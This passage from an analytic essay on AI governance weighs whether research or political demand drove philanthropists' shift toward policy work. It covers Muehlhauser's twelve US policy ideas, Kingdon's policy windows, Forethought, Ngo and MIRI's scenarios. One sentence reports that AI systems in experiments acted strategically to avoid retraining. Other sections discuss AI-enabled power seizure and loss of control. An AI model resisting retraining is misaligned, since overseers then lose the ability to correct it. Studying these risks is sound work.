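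A better test is what fellows did in office. Horizon's own profiles describe a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee who supported export controls, and a data scientist at the Commerce Department's export control bureau who studied how these controls might reduce AI and biological risks. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow around the time he introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American customers priority in buying advanced chips. His office didn't respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

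Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, considers this kind of work a conflict of interest even if nobody instructs the fellow. His objection is reasonable. A senator can reject a fellow's advice, but a busy office may never hear the alternatives if the fellow is its only AI specialist. Donors can also shape policy by choosing which expertise to fund, and Horizon's ban on money for particular policy outcomes doesn't prevent that.

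An office without its own specialist is likely to rely more on experts whom companies pay. Lazzaro reported that five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 26 times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. The sums aren't directly comparable, because a fellow inside a Senate office has better access than most lobbyists. Horizon publishes information about where past fellows worked, so reporters can at least ask those offices what the fellows did.

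People from funded groups who take government posts are not all paid in the same way. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) examines Benjamin Buchanan, whom Matheny hired from CSET to join him in the Biden administration. Open Philanthropy had provided nearly all of CSET's money, but taxpayers covered Buchanan's White House salary. Georgetown continued to pay him, and the federal government reimbursed it every month.

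Buchanan helped design restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later defended. That doesn't show that he acted for Anthropic's investors, and many national security officials favoured the restrictions for other reasons. Buchanan said that he had followed the law and the ethics rules, and that he took direction only from Biden and his senior staff. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

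### Relevance and freedom to do research

This work has made research on extreme risks much more relevant to governments. Loss of control over AI was mainly a research topic when Dafoe wrote his agenda in 2018, but developers that follow the EU Code now have to assess it. The British and American institutes could examine models that outside researchers had not yet seen.

Some of these gains did not last. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration later rescinded a rule on chip exports. The Code may last longer because it is based on a law that a new head of government cannot cancel alone.

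The effect on long-horizon research depends on the job. A vice-chair of the Code could keep a research post and continue publishing. A fellow at a think tank can usually write under their own name, although the host decides what they work on. Congressional staff mostly write for the legislator who employs them, and their best analysis may go into confidential memos. Officials may also have access to secret information that would help answer strategic questions, but they can't publish it.

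Government institutes can still fund research that is not tied to a pending decision and may not be needed for years. In 2025, for example, the UK AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for research on aligning AI systems with human intentions. This is technical work, however, rather than research on what governance should aim for.

Staff placed in government can also return to research. Buchanan, for example, was on leave from a professorship while he served in the White House. Horizon fellows seem less likely to return, since Binghamton University reports that more than 90% of the fellowship's alumni moved into full-time roles in policy and government. That figure does not measure how many researchers the field has lost, because those roles could include research jobs at think tanks and many fellows were never long-horizon researchers.

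Zwetsloot expected much of the benefit to come later, from having enough people in government who could answer policymakers' questions about new technology. Muehlhauser similarly advised people to build careers in institutions that would matter during an "AI crunch time". But Zwetsloot also thought that fellowships were too small to meet the need and that government should have this expertise permanently in-house.

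## The view that clearer goals and political demand justified the shift

Supporters of the shift think the main reason for funding so much research, uncertainty about which policies would help, had weakened by 2023. In 2020 Muehlhauser could name very few policies that he was confident would help. Three years later he tentatively favoured a dozen, and people kept asking him for more ideas. On this view, a funder that continued to commission studies would have missed a rare chance to act on its best guesses.

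### The case for moving to policy

The risks had become less speculative. Coefficient Giving pointed out that by 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all said that avoiding an AI catastrophe should be a global priority. Researchers had also seen AI systems behave strategically to avoid retraining, even in fairly simple experiments. These developments are evidence that the problem is real, but they don't show which law would reduce it.

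There were signs of agreement on solutions too. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. A majority supported each practice except one, and support was overwhelming for outside audits and for testing models for dangerous abilities. Two years earlier, Muehlhauser had found very little agreement about goals. But *New Survey* was about company practices, and someone can want companies to hire auditors while opposing a law requiring it.

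Political demand is easier to document. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue between Orpheus and hath on the online forum LessWrong, covers 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus had with staffers in May and June 2023. Many of the staffers asked for draft legislation. Orpheus thought Congress had few fixed views on AI and was unusually curious, but didn't know how long that would last. One commenter replied that offices hire many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen.

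Members of Congress also introduced many AI-related bills. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) analysed 150 of them from the Congress that sat from January 2023 to January 2025. Members can introduce bills with no prospect of passing, so the number is better evidence of attention than of readiness to legislate. Attention alone was a great change for groups that had worked on AI for years. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* describes the period as one its team had spent years preparing for.

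If groups concerned about catastrophic risk have no draft to offer, legislators will probably get one from someone else. A LessWrong commenter with experience in Washington said that lobbyists write bills, supervised by senior staffers who aren't very particular about the details. In September 2026, after autonomous cyberattacks had drawn Congress's attention to AI, OpenAI contacted several congressional offices to urge members to act. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, called for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

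The value of a safety group's draft depends on how much it differs from the text Congress would otherwise use. OpenAI was asking for mandatory national safety requirements, which many safety groups also want. OpenAI and these groups might differ mainly over whom the law covers and how large the penalties are, as the sponsors and opponents of SB 53 did.

Supporters also expect practical work to teach funders things that research can't. Coefficient Giving accepts that experts still disagree about how different policies would affect AI's risks and benefits, and says it responds by trying several approaches and adapting its strategy to what it learns. Muehlhauser took a similar view earlier, in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021). He thought strategic clarity might come from seeing how events unfold as well as from research, and that people with experience in government would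 better understand the constraints officials face.

People doing practical work quickly learn what officials and companies will accept. The drafters of SB 1047 learned within months that small developers feared its perjury clause, which a theoretical paper might never have revealed. But they didn't learn whether the bill would have made a catastrophe less likely. Muehlhauser had been unable to answer that kind of question in 2020, and a legislative campaign is a poor way to study it.

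### Muehlhauser's twelve ideas

On 17 April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, returned to his earlier remark that it was difficult to know which goals would clearly improve the outcome of transformative AI. "Much has changed since then", he wrote, without explaining what. He did mention that recent advances in AI had led many people to ask him for policy ideas. He suggested that the US government should:

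- control the export of frontier models;
- require security features on the most advanced chips;
- track those chips and license large clusters of them;
- require a licence to develop a frontier model;
- require strict information security for frontier models, including during training;
- require safety tests, some of them by an independent auditor;
- fund particular kinds of research on aligning, understanding and testing AI systems;
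- fund research on defensive information security;
- protect AI companies from antitrust action when they collaborate on safety;
- require reports of certain AI incidents;
- clarify developers' liability for physical and financial harm;
- create ways to shut down large clusters and training runs quickly.

Several of these depend on one another. A government can't easily enforce security rules for frontier models unless it knows who is training them, and one purpose of the licence is to provide that information. A developer could evade the licence by using chips that the government doesn't know about, so Muehlhauser also wanted to track chips. Security features on the chips could let a regulator monitor them without seeing the company's secrets, or switch them off remotely.

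He suggested the amount of compute that $1 billion could then buy as one possible threshold for export controls, which is ten times the training cost at which SB 1047 would later have applied. He also wanted some limits on access to models over the internet, because a customer could collect enough of a model's answers to train a smaller model that performs about as well.

Muehlhauser was not very confident in the list. He wrote that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny, and that any of them might do more harm than good even if he was right about the overall situation. As far as he knew, nobody had worked out any of them in enough detail for immediate use, though experts had begun drafting most of them. He said that many experts opposed each idea and that his post shouldn't convince anyone. The opinions were his own, not Open Philanthropy's. He was on Anthropic's board, unpaid and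 without shares.

He thought the United States generally regulated too much, but he proposed regulation here because the danger was so large. About half the AI experts who answered one survey saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Critics included the economist Tyler Cowen, who thought the proposal for chips amounted to surveillance of everyone's computers and would drive a lot of activity underground.

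Muehlhauser also explained why he had left some policies out. A year earlier he had weakly favoured subsidies for American chip manufacturing and AI research. Recent analyses had persuaded him that these subsidies would probably do slightly more harm than good, partly by bringing transformative AI closer, though he thought further analysis might change his mind again. He also suspected that a national computing cluster for researchers would be unhelpful, because it would let more people train dangerous models. Funded groups supported a state version of that idea, CalCompute, in both California bills.

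### Kingdon's policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon explained in 1984, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, why governments suddenly take up ideas that they have ignored for years. He had interviewed people in and around the US government who worked on health and transport. He concluded that three largely separate processes have to come together:

- Officials come to see a condition as a problem, perhaps because of a disaster or a worrying statistic.
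- Specialists develop proposals, often for years, and discard those that seem impractical or unacceptable.
- Political conditions change, for example through an election, a shift in public mood or pressure from organised groups.

A policy window is a limited period in which someone can attach a proposal to a problem that politicians want to solve. One of Kingdon's cases was the health maintenance organisation, which provides care for a fixed fee paid in advance. Doctors had run similar plans for decades. In 1970 the Nixon administration wanted a response to rising medical costs, and a physician called Paul Ellwood proposed these organisations. In 1973 Congress passed a law to promote them.

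Windows close when politicians feel they have dealt with the problem, when they fail and lose interest, when a sympathetic official leaves, or when nobody has a workable proposal. Suppose a window stays open for a year and a good bill takes nine months to write. A group that starts writing when the window opens has three months to find votes, while a group with a finished draft has the whole year. The staffers asked Orpheus for draft legislation, which takes the longest to produce.

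Some groups now seem ready for sudden attention. In 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter asking governments to "pace" the development of frontier AI. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, responded with an essay on whether to slow AI down. A few days later they and their colleagues published *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which they could hardly have developed from nothing in that time. "Low-regret" policies should be worth having whichever forecast of AI progress proves correct, so they are also a way to limit sign uncertainty.

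Kingdon's theory explains which proposals governments adopt, but not which ones they should adopt. A harmful bill that is ready in time can pass during the same policy window as a good one. The theory therefore gives funders a reason to pay for drafts before anyone asks for them, but funders still need another way to choose what to draft.

### Whether research or demand came first

The best-known argument about what caused the shift is in the comments on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. One participant claimed that AI governance was supposed to be held back by a lack of execution, not a lack of research. Someone replied that, until recently, the field had had very few policies to ask governments for. This raised the question of whether that had changed because people had finally done enough basic strategy research to know what to ask for.

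One participant in the thread replied that it hadn't seemed that way. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made the subject more prominent and concern about AI safety more respectable, and people in government suddenly wanted concrete suggestions. Another participant, Zach, mostly accepted the opposite explanation, attributing it to the first paragraph of Muehlhauser's list. Zach acknowledged not having worked in AI governance earlier and asked for counterexamples, such as good collections of policies from before 2022. Zach also thought they knew of one person who had given up a promising government career because the field had nothing for that person to promote.

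Zach read more into that paragraph than Muehlhauser had written, because "much has changed" could refer to research, the abilities of GPT-4, or the mood in Washington. Another participant suggested that people had become more willing to share ideas they already had. On this view, most public proposals were not much more concrete than before, and Muehlhauser's list consisted of high-level ideas that were far from the text of a bill.

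This view can be partly tested against publications from before November 2022, in which many of the twelve ideas already appeared as recommendations to companies. In 2020 Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of co-authors recommended developing security features for AI chips, studying how to arrange outside audits, and sharing more information about incidents. In 2021 Muehlhauser listed possible defences for developers of powerful AI, including secure hardware, background checks on staff, reporting policies and automatic fail-safes. He also already considered some kinds of alignment research clearly worth funding. By 2023 he wanted the government to require several practices that earlier authors had mostly recommended to industry.

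Lawyers and officials had worked on other ideas. In 2021, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined how competition law might affect cooperation between AI companies. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from the same year, would have required providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. In September 2022, the Commission proposed new liability rules for AI. The reader who disputed Muehlhauser's pessimism in the comments on *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* had suggested that any regulation should be led by experts and focus on outcomes. These examples partly answer Zach's request, but none is a collection of policies to reduce catastrophic risk in the United States.

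The earlier basis for licensing is weaker. In 2017 the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an agency that could require companies to get approval before releasing certain algorithms, by analogy with the regulation of medicines. Muehlhauser's licence would apply earlier, when a company develops a model. His proposal to track chips could draw on CSET's research into who makes them, which he had found especially informative, but that research does not cover how to license data centres.

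In a 2020 CSET brief, Carrick Flynn advised against new export controls on general-purpose AI software because they were unlikely to succeed. Muehlhauser's proposal for software export controls is narrower, since it covers only the most capable models, which were much more valuable in 2023 than in 2020. Even so, research had not settled the question in favour of controls.

Publication dates are an imperfect guide to when work began. Yonadav Shavit's detailed scheme for monitoring large training runs came out in March 2023, after ChatGPT, but he had probably started on it earlier. Political demand is also hard to date. According to 80,000 Hours, Markus Anderljung spent much of 2022 seconded to the UK Cabinet Office, advising on AI regulation. The US government also imposed major export controls on chips and chip-making equipment in October 2022.

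This evidence best fits the suggestion that people were sharing ideas they already had. Researchers had worked out many of the mechanisms before ChatGPT, and political attention then gave them a reason to turn the mechanisms into proposed laws. This is close to what Kingdon would have predicted. So the early research was useful, even if it didn't produce the confidence that Open Philanthropy had hoped for.

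### Why the cause matters

If research had shown that licensing or incident reporting would help, funders could reasonably have moved money from studying these policies to getting them adopted. If political demand came before that evidence, it may still be unclear whether a policy would do good or harm, because a senator's request for a bill is evidence that the bill might pass, but not that it would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

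Some people close to the field still find the effects of policy proposals hard to judge. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh, a visiting fellow at the AI safety research centre Constellation, calls near-term AI policy "confusing", apart from two recommendations. He found that some proposals looked excellent at first but failed when he traced their effects through a detailed scenario.

Acting under that uncertainty can still be right if the chance to act is about to disappear. In Muehlhauser's example of a $1 million grant with a 20% chance of harm, the grant is worth 20 units, and a perfect study beforehand would raise that to 40. Suppose the study takes a year and the policy window has probability *p* of still being open afterward. Waiting is then worth 40*p* units, so the funder should act at once if *p* is below 50%. The threshold varies with the chance of harm.

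| Chance of harm (chance of benefit stays at 40%) | Value of acting now | Value after a perfect study, if the window is still open | Act now if the chance that it stays open is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35 | 40 | 87.5% |
| 20% | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| 40% | 0 | 40 | Never |

The funder has less reason to wait if the study is less reliable. A study that finds half of the harmful cases and wrongly rejects a tenth of the beneficial ones would raise the value of the second grant only to 26 units. The funder should then wait only if the window has at least a 77% chance of staying open. But when a policy is as likely to do harm as good, the funder should not push it through just because the window is certain to close.

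Drafting and promoting a bill are separate decisions, which makes the choice easier. A funder can pay for a draft and a study at the same time, then decide whether to support the bill when the study ends or the political window is about to close. This costs more than either project alone, and somebody else may promote the draft once it is public. It would still let the funder prepare for the window without committing to a policy it doesn't yet understand.

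### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Open Philanthropy's internal memos from 2021 to early 2023 would be the most helpful evidence on why Muehlhauser came to recommend licensing. If they show his confidence in the policy rising after particular studies, research deserves much of the credit. If his confidence hardly changed but he began recommending licensing once officials asked about it, political demand is the better explanation. The abilities of the new models could also have changed his mind directly.

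Muehlhauser's published opinions on subsidies are some evidence that political demand alone doesn't explain the shift. Congress passed large subsidies for chip manufacturing in July 2022, so they were clearly popular with legislators. Yet over roughly the same period he went from weakly supporting such policies to weakly opposing them, and he credited analysis for the change. This is only one case, but it shows that he wasn't only adopting what politicians wanted.

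Another test would be how funders behave after demand falls. A funder that had become confident in a federal licensing law through research should keep preparing for it when a new administration loses interest, while one that mainly follows demand would move to whatever officials ask about next. Grants made after Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025 could therefore help distinguish the two, although a funder might also reasonably set aside a good policy that has no chance of passing.

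The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which Open Philanthropy commissioned from Rethink Priorities, asked 229 people with knowledge of longtermist AI governance how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals. It ran in October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and 107 people responded. Rethink Priorities shares the results only on request and sets conditions on passing them on.

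If most respondents already favoured licensing and audits when the survey was run, the field had formed its view before the surge in demand. If support was low at that point and rose soon afterwards, ChatGPT and the political reaction to it probably mattered more. A member of the survey team later wrote that events since the survey had opened "various policy windows", and mentioned a possible follow-up. The follow-up would need to reach the original respondents, since people who joined the field in 2023 or later may have done so because governments were asking for policies.

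## The view that long-horizon research has been neglected

The view that long-horizon research has been neglected combines three claims that need different evidence: that the field does too little of it, that the move into policy caused this, and that the field has lost capacity.

Many people think there is too little long-horizon research. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Macrostrategy research* estimates that probably only dozens of people do dedicated research on AI macrostrategy, the broadest form of strategy research. When Forethought launched in March 2025 to do more of this research, its founders thought many areas outside AI alignment were particularly neglected.

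It is harder to find anyone who blames the shift to policy for the neglect of long-horizon research. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Rose Hadshar and Lizka Vaintrob come closest in *Which questions can't we punt*. They object that some people treat strategy for the next few years as settled and think only implementation remains. That attitude would discourage research, but they don't say policy grants caused it.

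80,000 Hours notes that the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, both at Oxford, have shut down. The Future of Humanity Institute attributed its closure to difficulties with its faculty, and 80,000 Hours doesn't connect either closure with policy work. Nobody appears to have shown that the shift to policy development depleted the field's research capacity.

### Forethought's case

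Max Dalton, Will MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar started Forethought in mid-2024. They modeled it on the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team, and planned to write for specialists in think tanks, companies and government rather than work directly with policymakers. Their questions included how to govern an automated army, what rights digital beings should have, and how to divide resources in space.

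These questions sound remote, and Forethought's reason for studying them now is in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which it published on the day of the launch. Forethought expects AI to match the world's human researchers within two decades, perhaps much sooner, and then to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The calculation uses a standard type of growth model:

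growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^−2.4

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 means doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent −2.4 means new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If research effort grows by 4% a year, roughly its past rate, technology grows by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year.

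In the model, for progress to run ten times as fast for a decade, research effort would have to jump about 21.5-fold at once and then grow by 40% a year. That is a total increase of about 620-fold (21.5 × 1.4¹⁰). In Forethought's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for ten years, or about ten millionfold in total, which is far more than needed.

The margin is much smaller if the extra researchers have to wait for the same experiments. Forethought also tried a formula that allows for this, and the ten-millionfold increase then only just produced a tenfold speed-up. Forethought still expects the century of progress, partly because fields such as mathematics and computer science need few experiments.

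If Forethought is right, governments may have only months to settle questions that nobody is asking them today. One objection is that only alignment needs work in advance, because people could ask an aligned superintelligence to solve everything else. Forethought accepts this for some problems, such as finding new drugs, but not for those that arrive before superintelligence does.

The main example is concentration of power. Dictators depend on soldiers and officials who can desert them, but an automated army might obey one person indefinitely. Someone could use AI well short of superintelligence to seize a country, and would then control whatever superintelligence came later.

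Economic power could also become more concentrated, because a small head start can become an overwhelming lead even when two economies grow along the same path. Suppose both grow along the path e^(t²), with one of them a single period ahead. The leader's economy is e^(2t+1) times as large as the other's, or about 20 times at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2.

Some of the preparations in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* are already policies, such as spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across several democracies. Others, such as the law on property claims in space, would need a lot of research before anyone could draft a bill. Forethought calls the broader set of challenges "alarmingly neglected", which fits 80,000 Hours' estimate of dozens of researchers. But that estimate is a guess, and Forethought was seeking another $1–2 million in funding when it launched.

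### Macrostrategy and how policies fit together

Some researchers worry more about how few people combine work on existing topics than about missing topics. The forum post *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* divides macrostrategy into estimates of single quantities, such as when human-level AI will arrive, and "holistic" models that combine the estimates into advice. Its author guessed that fewer than 20 people were mainly trying to build such models, compared with hundreds working on alignment.

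The estimates affect one another. If human-level AI is ten years away, a research programme that needs fifteen is a poor investment, however promising it looks by itself. The author also expected the best projects to do more than 100 times as much good as the typical one. At that ratio, if a funder spent 90% of its money on a successful search for the best project, the remaining 10% would still do ten times as much good as spending the whole budget on typical projects.

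The post isn't evidence about the effects of the policy shift. It lists Google Brain and DeepMind as separate developers, so it predates their merger in April 2023, when the shift had barely begun. Its author also compared macrostrategy with technical alignment research, not with policy work, and thought people in AI governance seemed to have more comprehensive models than others.

AI governance does face the problem of fitting policies together. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a possible future in which countries hold back their AI projects because rivals threaten to sabotage them. For this to work, security at the leading projects must be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to see what is happening and interfere.

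One of Muehlhauser's twelve ideas was strict information security for frontier models, which makes sense if the main danger is theft. But if mutual threats keep the race slow, very good security could remove that restraint. A security specialist and a deterrence specialist could each do excellent work without noticing the conflict.

### Ngo's call for sociopolitical thinking

Richard Ngo thinks the neglected questions concern politics over the next few decades. In a 2024 talk, published as Ngo (2025), *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, he divided the history of AI safety into three waves: working out the basic ideas, building organisations, and now influencing governments and the wider world.

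He argued that the movement's success has made its mistakes more dangerous. A failed start-up mostly hurts its investors, but a movement that shapes regulation can do enormous harm by getting what it asks for. He compared it to environmentalism, which he blamed for worsening climate change by blocking nuclear power. AI safety campaigners might similarly obstruct useful safety techniques with badly designed rules, or centralise control of AI in a way that makes it easier to seize. This is Muehlhauser's sign uncertainty, applied to a whole movement instead of a single grant.

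Ngo saw two groups forming. People who fear that AI will let a few terrorists or a few companies do vast damage want central control of it, while people who fear that governments or companies will use AI to dominate everyone else want to spread it widely. Each group's solution makes the other's problem worse. Licensing frontier models, for example, keeps them away from terrorists but also lets the licensing authority decide who may build them. Ngo wanted people to design checks and balances as robust as those in a constitution, and to ask how governments could use AI to govern better.

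His talk also shows how easily this kind of thinking goes wrong. He attributed the gap between American and European economic growth mainly to regulation. A reader pointed out that between 2000 and 2022 the American economy grew 55% and the European Union's 35%, but their populations grew about 20% and 5%. With Europe's population growth, the American economy would have grown about 36% (1.55 ÷ 1.20 × 1.05 ≈ 1.36), which leaves almost no gap for regulation to explain. Another commenter, Raemon, agreed with much of the talk but thought Ngo's advice to be virtuous didn't tell people what to do.

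In Ngo's view, AI safety researchers had always been bad at political thinking, since they thought about the distant future of AI but paid little attention to the next 20 years of politics. He therefore supports the claim that there is too little research, but not the claim that policy work displaced a strong tradition of it.

### How policy work might displace research

The most obvious way policy work displaces long-horizon research is through deadlines. Officials need an answer by a certain date, whereas research on institutions after human-level AI can always be postponed. A researcher who answered two government consultations a month, at three days each, would spend more than a quarter of her working time on them.

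The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit founded in 2000, shows some of this pressure. It turned towards policy and communications from mid-2023, and its *Technical Governance Team* lists responses to two American consultations, on reporting rules for AI developers and on guidance against misuse. But MIRI's earlier work was mostly technical alignment research and field-building, so this change did not take people away from long-horizon governance research. GovAI did such research, but it is unclear whether advising governments replaced any of it.

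Experienced people may also leave for jobs with more influence. 80,000 Hours warns that macrostrategy researchers are less involved in policy circles than other governance researchers, and have less influence over the technology than safety researchers at AI companies. There are also few jobs in macrostrategy. 80,000 Hours suggests that people might first try governance or technical safety research, where it is easier to tell whether their work is good. Some of them will presumably stay there.

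The known job changes don't show people leaving long-horizon research for policy. The staff who left GovAI had mostly done applied research or managed programmes. Ngo moved in the opposite direction. According to the podcast Manifold, he worked on forecasting AI's abilities and risks on OpenAI's Governance team before becoming an independent researcher.

Grants could have a similar effect if funders prefer results they can see. A bill passes or fails within a year or two, but a paper on sharing power after human-level AI might prove useful only in a decade, if ever. 80,000 Hours points out that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's pioneering ideas about the moral status of AI are now on the agenda at Anthropic. A funder that judged their early work by its immediate effect on policy would probably have rejected it.

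Coefficient Giving asked applicants to consider whether their findings would have concrete implications, though it also invited strategic analysis. Forethought launched with money from two wealthy donors, enough to last until about March 2026. Its reliance on them might mean that larger funders were reluctant to pay for long-horizon research, but many new organisations start with a few private donors.

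Finally, groups may avoid ideas that would make them sound strange to officials. *Best practices already exist*, an essay about AI governance, describes the most direct example, in which about ten civil society organisations that privately believed in extinction risk signed a joint document that named no risks. However, they may have accepted vague wording to keep a coalition together, and a public statement doesn't show what the groups chose to research. Forethought's founders evidently saw a similar problem, because they promised to work outside the "Overton window", the range of ideas considered politically respectable.

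A broader version of this worry is that money has changed how people in AI safety think. The evidence is mostly personal testimony. *Pragmatisation the way forward*, a reply to another post by Ngo, describes him as arguing that money and power caused the community's norms to fail. Its author disagrees with his proposal to create new norms and prefers to work with the money and power.

The best measurements cover companies, not philanthropists. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared safety papers from five AI companies and six American universities. It found that the companies had increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, while only the universities still published research on ethics and bias.

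That pattern is consistent with employers influencing which questions people study, but the companies and universities also differ in staff and computing power. A study of philanthropy would need to compare what groups worked on before and after receiving large grants, and ideally compare those groups with similar ones whose applications failed.

### New groups and MIRI's research agenda

People who think the complaint is exaggerated can point to the groups that have appeared since the shift began. 80,000 Hours names 11 organisations where someone might do macrostrategy. They include the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI development, and ACS Research, which studies how people might gradually lose influence to AI. 80,000 Hours also reports that Coefficient Giving accepts expressions of interest from people who want to do macrostrategy.

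The list makes the field look larger than it is. Redwood Research mainly works on controlling and aligning AI systems, and a new AI strategy team at Rethink Priorities had not yet published anything. But many people do this research under another name. In *The New AI Policy Frontier*, Leicht mentions Saffron Huang and Sam Manning's work on preparing for AI's economic effects, and work by Séb Krier, Justin Bullock and Sam Hammond on updating institutions so that people keep a democratic say. A count of self-described macrostrategists would probably miss all five.

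Barnett and Scher's agenda is a more substantial reply, because it comes from the Technical Governance Team at MIRI, which had just moved towards policy. In May 2025 they set out about 400 research questions under four scenarios and rated how high each major risk is in each scenario.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
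| US National Project | The US government races to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies continue with little government intervention | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Countries slow down because rivals threaten their projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" means that harmful values or conditions, such as a worldwide authoritarian regime, become very hard to change. The ratings, which favour the Halt, are Barnett and Scher's own judgements. Someone who thought alignment was easier would rate the US National Project as less dangerous.

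The questions range from how to monitor computing power after a halt to how the United States could tell that its national project had become too dangerous. MIRI has since drafted an international agreement that it says would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications. In this case, strategy research and policy development each contributed to the other.

But the agenda also supports the view that too few people work on research. Barnett and Scher found earlier descriptions of such scenarios "often vague", and wrote that the world needed detailed plans that might work. Many of their questions were still a step or two away from being well-defined projects, and they expected their team to make progress on only a small subset of them.

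Muehlhauser had found little agreement after years of discussion, and more researchers might not produce more of it. The macrostrategy post's author thought the work had become easier because human-level AI seemed closer and would probably resemble existing language models. But this clearer picture soon became outdated. The author expected one of five developers, all Western, to build human-level AI. By early 2025, Forethought counted a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek among those that beat PhD-level experts on a set of science questions.

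The author also revised an estimate of how long it would take to go from AI that was not yet dramatic to a world run by AI or whoever controlled it. The first estimate was a year or two. After further thought, the author settled on a median of about 3.5 years, with a 90% range from six months to 15 years. A policy that takes five years to set up might be useless if the transition takes six months but very valuable if it takes 15 years.

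### Which questions can wait

Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and Vaintrob agree that strategy research is short of people, but would use the available researchers differently than Forethought would. They expect AI to eventually increase humanity's capacity for strategy research 100-fold, perhaps in about five years. Work done now on questions that can wait until then may add almost nothing, so they would focus on decisions that people must make before then.

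They would postpone most research on how to divide up space, on legal systems for superintelligent agents, and on coups that require very strong AI. They would keep studying how power might become concentrated in the next few years and which of society's checks and balances AI will weaken. They would also look far enough ahead to see which early choices will be hard to reverse.

One reader objected that nobody can be sure which questions will receive this extra work in time. Let *p* be the probability that they do, and suppose that present work is then worth only a hundredth as much. Its expected value, compared with a world where no help comes, is

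(1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ 100.

If *p*, the probability that AI will help, is 50%, the work keeps 50.5% of its value. At 90% it keeps about 11%, and at 99% about 2%. Someone would have to be almost certain that AI will help before treating the work as nearly worthless.

A commenter on *Which questions can't we punt* accepted its mathematics but disagreed with its framing. The commenter argued that if research matters mainly in worlds where AI help comes late, researchers should study those worlds specifically. They also need to ask how much influence they would have there, because such worlds look worse in general. This argument seems right for detailed plans, which depend heavily on circumstances, but it is less persuasive for basic questions about power and institutions, which come up whether or not AI help arrives on time.

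### Research on AI already in use

Strauss and colleagues think the serious gap is in research on AI that people already use. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178 concerned safety or reliability. They sorted the papers with the help of an OpenAI model, o3-mini, and searched titles and abstracts for terms related to particular risks.

Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Strauss and colleagues argue that laboratory tests can't replace this research, because a model's behavior depends on the user, the prompt and the software around it. Outside developers can also build products on a model without the safeguards in the company's own app.

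Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a lack of data. A company can see how millions of people use its chatbot, but has little reason to publish evidence that the chatbot gives bad financial advice. Independent researchers might publish it but can't see the records. Strauss and colleagues therefore want companies to give outside researchers access to usage data, with some legal protection for companies that do. Long-horizon research mostly needs salaries and time, so a funder could pay for more of it without any company's cooperation.

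The percentages are rough, because a paper can discuss medical use without mentioning it in the title or abstract. Strauss and colleagues also use "AI governance research" to mean technical and applied work on safety and reliability, and did not set out to sample think tanks such as GovAI. Their figures therefore can't show whether long-horizon research is more or less neglected than research on deployed AI.

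Research on deployed AI and long-horizon research could both be short of researchers, and they overlap in places. Strauss and colleagues want more research on persuasion, and Forethought lists extremely persuasive AI among the dangers to society's ability to make good decisions. Records of how today's chatbots change people's opinions would help with both. Other data on deployed AI, such as hospital data on chatbot errors, won't help anyone decide who should control an automated army.

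## The view that too much still goes to research

Jason Green-Lowe argued in 2025 that the AI governance field had too many researchers and too few people taking their ideas to politicians. He was then executive director of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington. He accepted that a new field needs research and thought the concentration on it had been right ten years earlier, but he believed that by 2025 researchers had done enough of that work.

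His meetings with congressional offices had convinced him of this. In December 2024, at least five offices, including some of Judiciary Committee members, were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. In April 2025, the director of a district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is. Answering such questions doesn't require new research, but it does require someone to be available to the offices.

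### Green-Lowe's count

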